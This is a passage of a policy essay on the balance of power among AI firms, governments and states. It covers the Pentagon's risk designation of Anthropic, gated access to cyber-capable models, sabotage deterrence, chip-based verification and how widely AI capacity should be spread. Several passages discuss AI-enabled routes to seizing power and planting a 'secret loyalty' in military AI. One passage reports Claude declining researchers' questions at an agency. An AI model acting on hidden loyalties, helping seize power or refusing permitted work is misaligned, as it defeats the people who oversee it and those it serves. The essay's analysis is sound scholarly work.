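In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by trying to make a public example of the company. The appeals court saw no retaliation because, in its view, Hegseth had acted over Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had told the Pentagon a possible operation would break the company's terms of use.

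By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the court cited. Hegseth had not followed the procedure the law required before he acted, but the majority treated this as a harmless error.

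Under the majority's reading of the law, a supplier can be a risk without any hostile intent if it might limit functions that the government considers necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have required malicious intent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that agencies could now use the law against other American firms whose restrictions get in their way.

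Anyone who wants firms to restrain governments has to accept part of the Pentagon's argument, that a supplier able to stop an unlawful operation could also stop a lawful one while soldiers depended on it. The Pentagon can't remove that danger without also removing the protection against unlawful operations, unless someone other than the supplier quickly decides which operations are lawful. American courts may be too slow to do this, since they took six months to rule on the designation itself.

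On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the administration asked the court to refuse it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was apparently still pending in early December.

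### When a competitor accepts the terms

The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard a few days before Trump's order. Hours after the order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said that it shared Anthropic's objections to domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that its contract protected against both by referring to existing law and Pentagon policy. After public criticism, it added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. But the Pentagon can change its own policies, so it could weaken part of this protection itself.

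A supplier's refusal stops a government only if every other capable supplier also refuses. Suppose each supplier has a 70 per cent chance of refusing a particular use, independently of the others. With one supplier, refusal would block the government 70 per cent of the time. With three suppliers the figure falls to 34 per cent, and with five to 17 per cent. Extra suppliers therefore protect a government from refusals, just as they protect an army from a supplier suddenly switching off its service. Spreading the ability to build frontier models among more firms gives each firm less power to stop a government by refusing.

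Weingast's ruler kept power by robbing the farmers and sharing the proceeds with the merchants. The Pentagon could similarly punish one firm and give its business to another. OpenAI publicly opposed the designation of its rival Anthropic, and Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but both kept supplying the Pentagon. They gave up little by helping, although the September ruling would apply equally to any restrictions of their own. Competitors that agreed to refuse a customer might also break antitrust law.

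If Congress prohibited AI analysis of bulk data on Americans without a warrant, a firm could not win a contract by agreeing to do it. Congress also has a democratic mandate, which Anthropic lacks. The law's effectiveness would depend on whether anyone could detect violations in classified programmes and whether the executive obeyed the courts.

### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic never used its quickest power, which was to cut off the military's access to Claude without warning. It offered to keep supplying Claude while the military moved to other systems, and CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. A sudden cutoff could have endangered soldiers and would have confirmed the Pentagon's argument about unreliable suppliers. A responsible firm will find this power hardest to use during a war, which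 is also when a government has most reason to demand exceptions.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms brought the dispute into the open, where judges, other companies and the public could take sides. If the company had quietly accepted them, few people outside the Pentagon would have known what the terms were. But there is no public evidence that the refusal prevented any surveillance or kept any weapon out of use.

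The government did not force Anthropic to give in. On 19 November the company listed its shares on Nasdaq and, according to Adevărul, raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the value of the Pentagon contract. Anthropic claims the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has confirmed. A small company with the Pentagon as its main customer would probably have given in.

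Neither side could overpower the other by the means it was willing to use, so a kind of balance existed. The balance protected Anthropic's freedom to refuse work much better than it protected the people the work might have affected.

### Who receives the most dangerous models

Firms also decide who else may use their models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a small group of partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. In September OpenAI said it would use Daybreak, its own programme for defenders, to widen access to models with looser restrictions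 on cyber work. The public version of its newest model refuses advanced cyber requests.

Developers have to use AI to repair their software because attackers will use AI to find the holes. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to the police needing cars to catch criminals who have cars. But the same model can both find and repair holes, so the partners who use it also know about flaws before everyone else does.

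Since August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have had voluntary agreements that let a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. A balance of power depends partly on other holders seeing a lead before it becomes too large to resist, and early access helps governments do that. But the American agreements do not let the institute block a release, and a firm can end them. Officials could also misuse what they learn, for instance by keeping a newly found flaw for their own spies instead of reporting it.

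In May, two months after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk, Michael told CNBC that Mythos was a separate national security matter for the whole government because it could find and patch flaws. A government that wants a firm's best model has a reason to keep talking to the firm even while punishing it, which gives the firm some leverage as long as its model stays ahead.

### The case for and against private gatekeepers

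A firm is the first to know what its new model can do, and it can restrict access the same day, whereas a legislature might need a year. Estimates from late 2025 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the leading models, so holding a model back could give defenders roughly that long to prepare. Having several firms decide separately also keeps one government from controlling all access. In a CBS interview quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei worried that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He preferred some form of joint oversight by elected governments.

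Critics object as much to firms making these decisions as to the decisions themselves. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, ask why the choice to release a dangerous capability should rest mainly with the firms that gain from moving first. El Heraldo's *Cinco nombres* (2026) warns that if a few companies choose who gets the most advanced models, the recipients will have a structural advantage over everyone else. Commercial interests are also involved in the choice, since Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. Obsolete argues that when companies consult the public, they still decide how to use the answers and never ask whether to build the technology at all.

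How well a firm can restrict access to dangerous capabilities also depends on its competitors. If five firms can build a model that breaks into banks, the least careful of them determines how restricted access is. The case for letting firms decide who gets access is therefore reasonably good for a delay of some months, with a published list of recipients and a clear date when the restrictions end. The case for a permanent arrangement is much weaker, because each firm's restrictions become less useful as others catch up, and any firm that stays ahead gains lasting power to choose who can defend themselves.

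### Rules that firms write for themselves

In January 2026 Anthropic published a revised "constitution" for Claude, describing the values and behaviour it wants from the model. The document requires Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. The political economist Andy Hall, in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), admires the document but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at any time.

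Hall compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who abolished torture and favoured religious tolerance but left no structure that bound his successors to do the same. He draws three requirements for limiting power from the history of constitutions: power has to be divided, those who hold it have to be worse off breaking the rules than keeping them, and the arrangement has to outlast the people who made it. Hall thinks Anthropic's document meets none of these requirements because no one outside the company can punish it for a breach. He sees the same weakness in OpenAI's and Google's published principles.

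A public document still has some value because it gives employees, customers and legislators a shared standard for judging the company. If Anthropic deleted the passage about illegitimate power, they would all notice at the same time. They would still need a way to penalize the company, and the most capable firm might be the hardest to leave.

Under Hall's proposal, the enforcer could be a government, an independent trust, or an insurer with a right to inspect the firm, as long as the firm can't dismiss it or change the contract alone. As a first step, he suggests an outside board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to safety tests and internal deliberations. A board vote or an employee petition could delay any deployment by 90 days.

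A firm that accepts outside control may fall behind its competitors. If capacity doubles every four months, a 90-day delay that stopped all of a firm's progress would leave a previously equal rival with about 1.7 times its capacity. The actual gap should be smaller, since the firm can continue its research while it waits to deploy. Hall proposes that each firm promise to accept outside control on condition that its main rivals do too, an approach states use in arms control. This could work among three or four firms, but if one refused, the others would not be bound either.

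The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 fails Hall's test. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which had lost its appeal four days earlier. They committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves the audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. Auditors would therefore report any serious breach to the people responsible for it.

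Even Hall's independent board would need a court to enforce its contract, and the court would need the government to carry out its judgment. Hall's proposal therefore works best when the government wants to restrain the firm, and is much weaker when the two are partners.

### When the firm and the government take the same side

Suppose a government has 10 units of force, the leading AI firm has 6, and everyone else in the country has 8 combined. As before, the calculation uses the ratio form of the contest function with a decisiveness of 3.

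| Who tries to take control | Strength on each side | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, against everyone else and the government | 6 against 18 | 4% |
| The government, against everyone else and the firm | 10 against 14 | 27% |
| The government, while the firm stays out | 10 against 8 | 66% |
| The government and the firm together | 16 against 8 | 89% |

Neither an AI firm nor a government could take control alone if the other resisted. But if the firm just stays neutral, the government is likely to win, and if the firm actively helps, resistance is almost hopeless. When two parties are each other's main check, an agreement between them removes both checks. They may not have to break any law if the agreement consists of contracts, permits and favourable treatment.

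Such an agreement would be less decisive if there were several firms. If three firms had 2 units each and one joined the government, each side would have 12 units, provided the other two firms resisted. Having more firms therefore protects the public better against an alliance, although it also makes it easier for a government to replace a firm that refuses.

The partners also have reason to distrust each other. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a partner with more than half of the remaining force will eliminate the other once they have won. Here the government would have 10 of the 16 units, so the firm should expect it to take over the data centres afterwards. The firm could protect itself by keeping control of updates that the government's machines need, or by giving those machines a secret loyalty to the firm. It might also decide that refusing is more dangerous than joining, particularly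 after seeing a competitor lose its contracts for refusing.

A willing developer could build a leader the kind of military AI that Forethought fears, one loyal only to that leader. Dean Ball adds a financial motive for such a partnership in *These Parchment Barriers*. Ball heads an OpenAI team that studies the future of free societies, but he writes there in his own name. He expects that states may soon be able to raise revenue from data centres instead of human labour. A leader who relied on that revenue would need a bargain with whoever runs the data centres, and the public would have little to offer either of them.

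In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates how likely different routes are and puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what those in control of them intend. If there is a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold, the estimate falls to about 12 per cent, plus any risk from scenarios where either is false.

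Routes to concentrated power that run through a company leader make up only about 8 per cent of the total risk, mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and would be strong enough to block it. More than half of the total risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company, and an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. The alliance ranks high because the government that would otherwise have stopped the company is helping it.

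These figures combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. The order of the routes is more informative than the percentages, but even the order depends on governments noticing a firm's lead in time. Cotra worries more about companies. The leading firms are now within a few months of one another, but if AI systems start speeding up AI research, one firm could pull ahead while every army comes to depend on AI for its defence. A government that could not defend itself without a firm's models would have much less power to restrain that firm.

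Alliances can also grow slowly, without anyone planning them. According to Mukunda, almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons in the 1770s held shares in the East India Company or received payments from it. Parliament could have restrained the company at any time, but many of its members profited from leaving it alone.

Closeness between AI firms and governments can be hard to judge from outside. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel to advise the Pentagon on future military technology. Musk, whose xAI develops frontier models, helps lead it alongside Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, and the former politician Newt Gingrich. Three watchdog groups sued because the panel met in private, as IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports, and a federal judge ordered the Pentagon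 to preserve its records. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the project, said participants would gain no advantage in government purchasing. No public evidence shows that the panel has acted improperly. But the Pentagon also buys AI from firms like Musk's, and while the meetings are closed, outsiders can't tell whether it is getting independent advice.

Keeping power balanced when AI firms and the government ally therefore requires a third party with its own information and authority. Congress is the obvious candidate in the United States, and the Democrats take control of it in 2027. Many of them want action on AI, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). But Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* notes that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White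 House when Congress asks about their government work, and to work with the White House on their replies. If contractors comply, the executive will have a chance to shape information about its dealings with firms before Congress receives it.

Genoa protected its podestà from local influence by barring him from doing business with the citizens and making him leave when his term ended. A similar rule today could bar officials who buy or test AI from owning shares in its developers, and from working for them for several years after leaving office. This would make developers less likely to gradually capture those officials, but it would do little to prevent a president from making an agreement directly with the head of a firm.

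## What a balance between states does for limits at home

A president and a firm that agreed to rule together would still face other countries with armies and AI of their own. Those countries might stop any single state from dominating the world, but their rivalry would not necessarily limit what each government can do to its own people.

The United States, Russia and China deter one another with nuclear weapons, so none of them can conquer the others without unacceptable losses. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) credit nuclear deterrence with keeping the great powers stable, but they also point to the extreme power that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin have accumulated at home. Soviet leaders held such power too. In June 1962, Soviet troops fired on striking workers in Novocherkassk and killed more than twenty. The American missiles that deterred a Soviet attack on the United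 States did not protect the strikers, who were in the same position as the villagers under the four warlords.

Rivalry between states has sometimes helped citizens. Britain gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, partly because so many who lacked it had fought in the war. In 1952 the US Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial segregation was feeding Soviet propaganda, and two years later the court ruled against segregated schools. But the British reform came from a government that needed millions of soldiers, and automation would remove that need. The American reform depended on a government that cared about its reputation abroad.

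### How often states have stopped a conqueror

According to balance-of-power theory, when one state threatens to dominate, the others stop it by forming alliances, building up their own forces and copying its methods. Most of the evidence comes from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler, so even the claim that rival states prevent domination is less secure than it may seem.

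A group of political scientists and historians tested the theory on older and non-European cases in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), and a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). The book's eight case studies cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome (in two studies), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as mainly hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, even if some neighbours remain free. By that standard, their cases repeatedly resulted in domination instead of balance. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and also found strong evidence against the idea that balance is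 the normal condition.

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing might fail. Distant states leave resistance to the rising power's neighbours, and a weak neighbour may prefer mild subjection to the risk of destruction. States also misjudge who the main threat is, so an alliance against an old empire can help a new one rise. Copying a stronger rival's army or tax system may require reforms that powerful people at home will block. Some conquerors govern what they take well enough to use it in the next war, so each conquest makes them harder to stop.

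Several of these problems occurred together in ancient China. Between 230 and 221 BCE the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another, after bribing their officials and breaking up their alliances. Rivalry with other states had also led Qin to tighten control over its own people. To raise more soldiers and taxes, its government had registered households, put them into groups, and made the households in each group liable for one another's crimes.

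None of these older states had nuclear weapons, which let a country deter an attack without waiting for a coalition. The record is therefore most worrying if AI could let an attacker disarm a nuclear power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers this far from certain, because the attacker would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

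*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), that would take effect before any state gained such an advantage. According to AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the same name, a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can threaten its rivals, or loses control of it and endangers everyone. Since rivals would be in danger either way, they would threaten to sabotage the project, and the threat might be enough to stop it.

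The sabotage could start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that MAIM can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, because it relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. They consider today's AI projects easy targets because the data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

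Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold adds that a sudden jump in capability could surprise everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems and that their proposals for inspections and shared information would reduce them. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers an unregulated race, but it leaves the detection problem unsolved, because a data centre running automated research may look much the same from outside as one used to answer customers' questions.

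Hendrycks and Khoja's main threshold for sabotage is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. David Abecassis objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds if the time proved shorter. They also argue that a threshold need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice a cyberattack that took down the power grid, whereas AI's share of research could rise gradually, with no day on which a rival clearly crossed the line.

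Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage destroys only the project, the state will go ahead unless it expects sabotage to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. If sabotage also causes 40 in damage elsewhere, a 65 per cent chance of success is enough to deter the state. The threat of a more destructive attack is therefore a stronger deterrent, but such an attack is also more likely to start a war.

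Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that ignores it. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to stop would reveal its intentions. They also think that tying the most severe threats to the riskiest methods would push the state towards safer ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security made cyberattacks and covert sabotage impossible, only missile strikes would be left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default, but describes their stability as very uncertain.

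MAIM would help limit power at home by preventing a government from acquiring an AI system strong enough to overpower everyone in its own country. It would not stop that government from using weaker AI to track dissidents or run an automated police force, because neither threatens another nuclear power. It could also make domestic safeguards harder to build. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals are alarmed, but a laboratory vulnerable to foreign sabotage may also be vulnerable to someone who wants to plant a secret loyalty.

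### How a race could weaken limits at home

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They point out that whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. A race would increase the danger by leaving less time for oversight and encouraging secrecy. Protecting the project from spies would probably also require concentrating it in fewer places, under closer surveillance.

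The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is an example of how secrecy can weaken oversight. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wasteful war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington state. The secretary of war told him it was secret, and Truman dropped the inquiry. He learned the details of the bomb only after becoming president in 1945. Congress did not lose its authority permanently, and the following year it put atomic energy under a civilian commission. That precedent may not hold for an advanced AI system, which, unlike the bomb, might be able to police a city and replace an army.

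Military competition also gives a government a reason to automate its forces sooner. If a rival's drones react in a second, an army that waits for a human decision may lose the battle. Automation also makes the army less dependent on soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. A government could keep machines built for foreign wars out of domestic policing, but only under a rule that someone else could enforce.

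Katzke and Futerman deny that a race is inevitable. They think the great powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expected the others to do the same. In their example, two states each get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back too.

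The result depends heavily on what winning alone is worth. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would not race. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman think winning alone is worth little, because the winner could face a war, lose control of the system or lose its own democracy. A leader who expected to personally control the system might value winning much more than the country would.

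### What a democracy risks by falling behind

Supporters of racing answer that a constitution does not bind a foreign army. In 1940 Germany invaded Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium. Their parliaments and courts worked, but their armies were too weak to protect them. The four countries recovered their institutions in 1944 and 1945 because an alliance of other states defeated Germany. In this case a balance between states did protect limits at home, which none of the four could have done alone.

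Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give its owners complete dominance over everyone else. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They argue that a democracy might still recover from an over-powerful AI project of its own through elections, courts or public resistance, while one under foreign domination would first have to defeat the foreign power. The argument would also hold if a stronger state only threatened to invade, for instance to make a weaker one hand over exiles or censor its newspapers.

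This is a good argument for a democracy to remain strong enough to resist, but a weaker one for trying to dominate first. A country can be some way behind in AI without losing its independence, as long as its nuclear forces or its allies can deter an attack. Katzke and Futerman draw a related distinction between preserving a general technological advantage and racing to build superintelligence. But if AI could disarm a nuclear power, a small lag might be fatal. The case for racing would then be much stronger, and so would a rival's case for attacking the leading project early.

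If a policy kept an autocracy from overtaking the democracies by binding a democratic leader more closely to an AI company, it would make one of nonplus's two largest routes to extreme power less likely and the other more likely, so it might gain very little.

### Chips that enforce an agreement

States could reduce both dangers by agreeing to limits that each can check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies AI chips with an added processor, protected by a tamper-resistant enclosure, that can prove what the chip has done and restrict what it does next. Two states might, for example, use such chips to cap the size of training runs or to check that each is keeping a promise to share its best models. Aarne and Petrie consider preserving a balance of power as one use of the chips.

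Both sides would first have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security chips to fall short, because manufacturers built them for lower stakes and often in a hurry. A state might also suspect a hidden weakness, like those people have suspected the US National Security Agency of putting into two encryption standards. One solution is to send everything through two processors, one made by each side, and lock the chip if their results differ. But the two processors need a shared enclosure that neither side can open, and the science of such physical protection is much less developed than cryptography.

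Inspectors would also have to watch production. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing about one finished device in a thousand. If a state had compromised 1,000 devices, this would catch at least one about 63 per cent of the time. With 100 compromised devices the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and with one it is 0.1 per cent. A state training a large model in secret would need many compromised devices, so sampling would work fairly well. Stealing a finished model may take only one, so preventing theft would depend on other safeguards.

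A state could also get around the cap by stockpiling chips without the added processor or making more in secret. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, with national intelligence agencies looking for violations. The cap would also need regular revision. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates, a cap meant to hold capability constant would have to fall by two thirds a year.

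If changing the chips' rules required a foreign state's approval, a government would be bound by rules it could not change alone. This unusual constraint meets part of the definition of limited government. But the two governments would choose the rules, and neither has much reason to include its own citizens' rights. They could also agree to loosen the rules for themselves while keeping them for everyone else.

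### Promises from the strongest state

A leading state might instead try to convince others that it would not use its lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this "restraint" and examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. One way is to ensure that the government would suffer for breaking its promise, for instance by making the promise publicly so that its reputation is at stake. Another is an action they call a "foreclosure guarantee", which makes the threatened attack difficult or impossible.

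Public promises may not restrain a state that becomes overwhelmingly powerful. A penalty that matters today may be trivial by then, and voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. The people in charge can also change, or change their minds once they could win easily. An adversary therefore has to judge how a future government would act in circumstances that no government has faced.

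American promises can prevent a war more easily when the adversary is uncertain whether AI will give the United States an advantage. For example, an adversary might expect to lose 100 if the United States attacked it with superior AI, and 30 if it fought a preventive war that removed the danger. It would then start the war if it put the chance of an American attack above 30 per cent. Say it sees an 80 per cent chance that AI can provide such an advantage, a 70 per cent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then attack. The combined chance is about 34 per cent, so it goes to war. If American promises lower the 60 per cent to 50, the combined chance falls to 28 per cent and the adversary waits. If the adversary were certain that AI could provide the advantage and that the United States would get it first, the promises would have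 to lower the 60 per cent to below 30 to prevent the war.

Patell and Guest also discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set an AI model's behaviour, and changing how the government handles internal AI use and war powers. Foreign governments would need a way to confirm that the military was running the model with those rules and that nobody had retrained a copy. Holding AI capabilities in escrow or giving other states defensive shields might be more convincing, but Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative because they depend partly on technology that does not exist.

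Limits at home could make such promises more believable. A president who needs Congress's consent to use military AI, and whose officers and machines refuse unlawful orders, can't break a promise as easily as a ruler who commands everything alone. Similarly, the king's promises in Myerson's story were believable because his court of captains could desert him. But Congress would protect foreigners only if it was willing to refuse the president when an attack looked likely to succeed.

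## How widely to spread capacity, and which kinds

Sharing an AI capability and sharing control over it carry nearly opposite risks, though proposals to spread AI capacity often treat them as the same thing. A congress with some control over the army a president commands can refuse him without having an army of its own. Giving ten agencies a dangerous weapon each creates ten places where someone might misuse it, while requiring all ten to approve the use of a single weapon makes it hard to use even when the country needs it.

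### The case against more holders

Opponents of dispersal argue that each new holder of a dangerous capability adds a chance of disaster, because any holder might misuse it or lose it to a thief. Few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and those who do have usually lacked the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. Its later sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, in 1995, killed more than a dozen people. A capable AI system might give such groups the skill they lack.

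The danger is greater under offence dominance, when attacking is cheaper or easier than defending. Suppose an attack on a water supply costs $1 million to prepare, and protecting each of a country's 500 waterworks also costs $1 million. The defenders must then spend 500 times as much as the attacker, and they still have power stations and hospitals to protect. Threats of retaliation restrain states, but they do little against an attacker whom nobody can identify or who expects to die. A developer also can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. A government could try to control materials instead of AI, but watching every laboratory that might make a dangerous virus would require so much surveillance that distributing AI widely could produce the overbearing state it was meant to prevent.

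A state without superior force may also fail to protect anyone. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power over them live in constant fear, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. He blamed the English Civil War partly on the belief that king, Lords and Commons shared sovereign power. In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory.

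In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast list political control of a consolidated military as one of three conditions for a society to open its politics and economy to everyone. In the older kind of society they describe, powerful people have armed followers and keep the peace by sharing out privileges. On this view, giving several holders their own AI forces would return a society to that older arrangement.

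What Hobbes feared happened on the scale of one city in Culiacán, Mexico, in October 2019. Soldiers captured Ovidio Guzmán, a son of the drug trafficker known as El Chapo, and cartel gunmen blocked roads and fired on troops across the city until the government let him go. That afternoon the state could not enforce the constitutional rights of the people of Culiacán.

These are good arguments against private AI armies, but weaker ones against dividing control within a state. Weber's monopoly concerns who may authorise force, so many bodies can use it under one state. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, none of which claims to be sovereign. A president and a legislature can likewise share the political control of the military that North and his co-authors require. Hobbes would have objected to sharing it, but he also thought a monarch would look after his subjects because his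 own riches and strength came from theirs, a reason that disappears if machines supply both.

### How many holders are safest

If each holder has an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophic misuse each year, the chance that at least one of *n* holders causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 5 per cent with five holders and 63 per cent with 100. Over ten years, the risk with five holders is about 40 per cent.

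A single holder is also dangerous because nobody else can stop it from seizing power. The table uses an assumed risk of 10 per cent a year with one holder, which falls in proportion as others join. The figures for both risks are invented.

| Holders | Catastrophic misuse | Seizure of power | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 2% | 6.8% |
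| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.1% | 63.4% |

Three holders are safest in this example. When both risks are small, the best number of holders is roughly the square root of *s*/*p*, where *s* is the risk that a sole holder seizes power and *p* is the risk that any given holder misuses the capacity. If better defences cut *p* to 0.1 per cent, the best number rises to ten and the total risk falls to about 2 per cent. If a more dangerous model raises *p* to 10 per cent, one holder is best.

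Nobody knows the real values, and the hundredth holder would probably be less careful than the first. The risks may also not be independent. If all five holders use the same flawed model, disasters are rarer than they would be with independent risks, but one flaw could affect everyone at once. The two outcomes may not be equally bad, either. A ruler who can't be removed might last for generations, and an engineered pandemic might kill more people than any tyrant has. Two people who agree on every probability could still prefer different numbers of holders because they disagree about which outcome is worse.

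### How far supporters of a balance would go

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, makes one of the most hopeful cases for wide distribution in his essay "Balance of power" (December 2025). He fears big government, big business and big mobs, and thinks that distance and the difficulty of running large organisations used to limit all three. Automation makes large organisations easier to run, and companies can sell products that people can use but not copy or alter, so he wants technology to spread faster. His examples of how to do this are the European Union's rule that devices share a standard charging port, bans on contracts that stop employees from joining competitors, and tools that work with a company's product without its permission.

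He accepts that this would also spread the means of doing harm, so he combines it with what he calls d/acc, which favours defensive technologies that don't depend on a central authority. Examples include air filtering against pandemics and software with mathematical proofs of security. In the calculation above, defences that made nine out of ten catastrophic attacks harmless would raise the safest number of holders from three to ten.

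This works only if the defences are in place before the dangerous capability spreads and cover nearly every kind of attack, since an air filter, for example, does nothing against a drone. Buterin's legal remedies also require a government strong enough to impose them on the largest companies, and they would do little to limit that government's own weapons.

Dean Ball (2026) takes a more moderate position in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the post that launched his OpenAI team's blog. He starts from Madison's doubts in *Federalist 48* about "parchment barriers", or written limits on power. In Ball's account, the American founders responded by setting ambitions against each other, but did not aim for maximum decentralisation. He compares their design to a solar system, with moons orbiting planets and planets orbiting a central sun.

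Ball thinks the balance is wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people, or if individuals lack broad access to and control over the tools they use to exercise their freedom. He would allow collective restrictions for a small category of serious risks and keep them as narrow as possible. He wants any AI system's action that could injure bystanders or damage their property to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, but thinks people should remain free to use AI anonymously in many settings.

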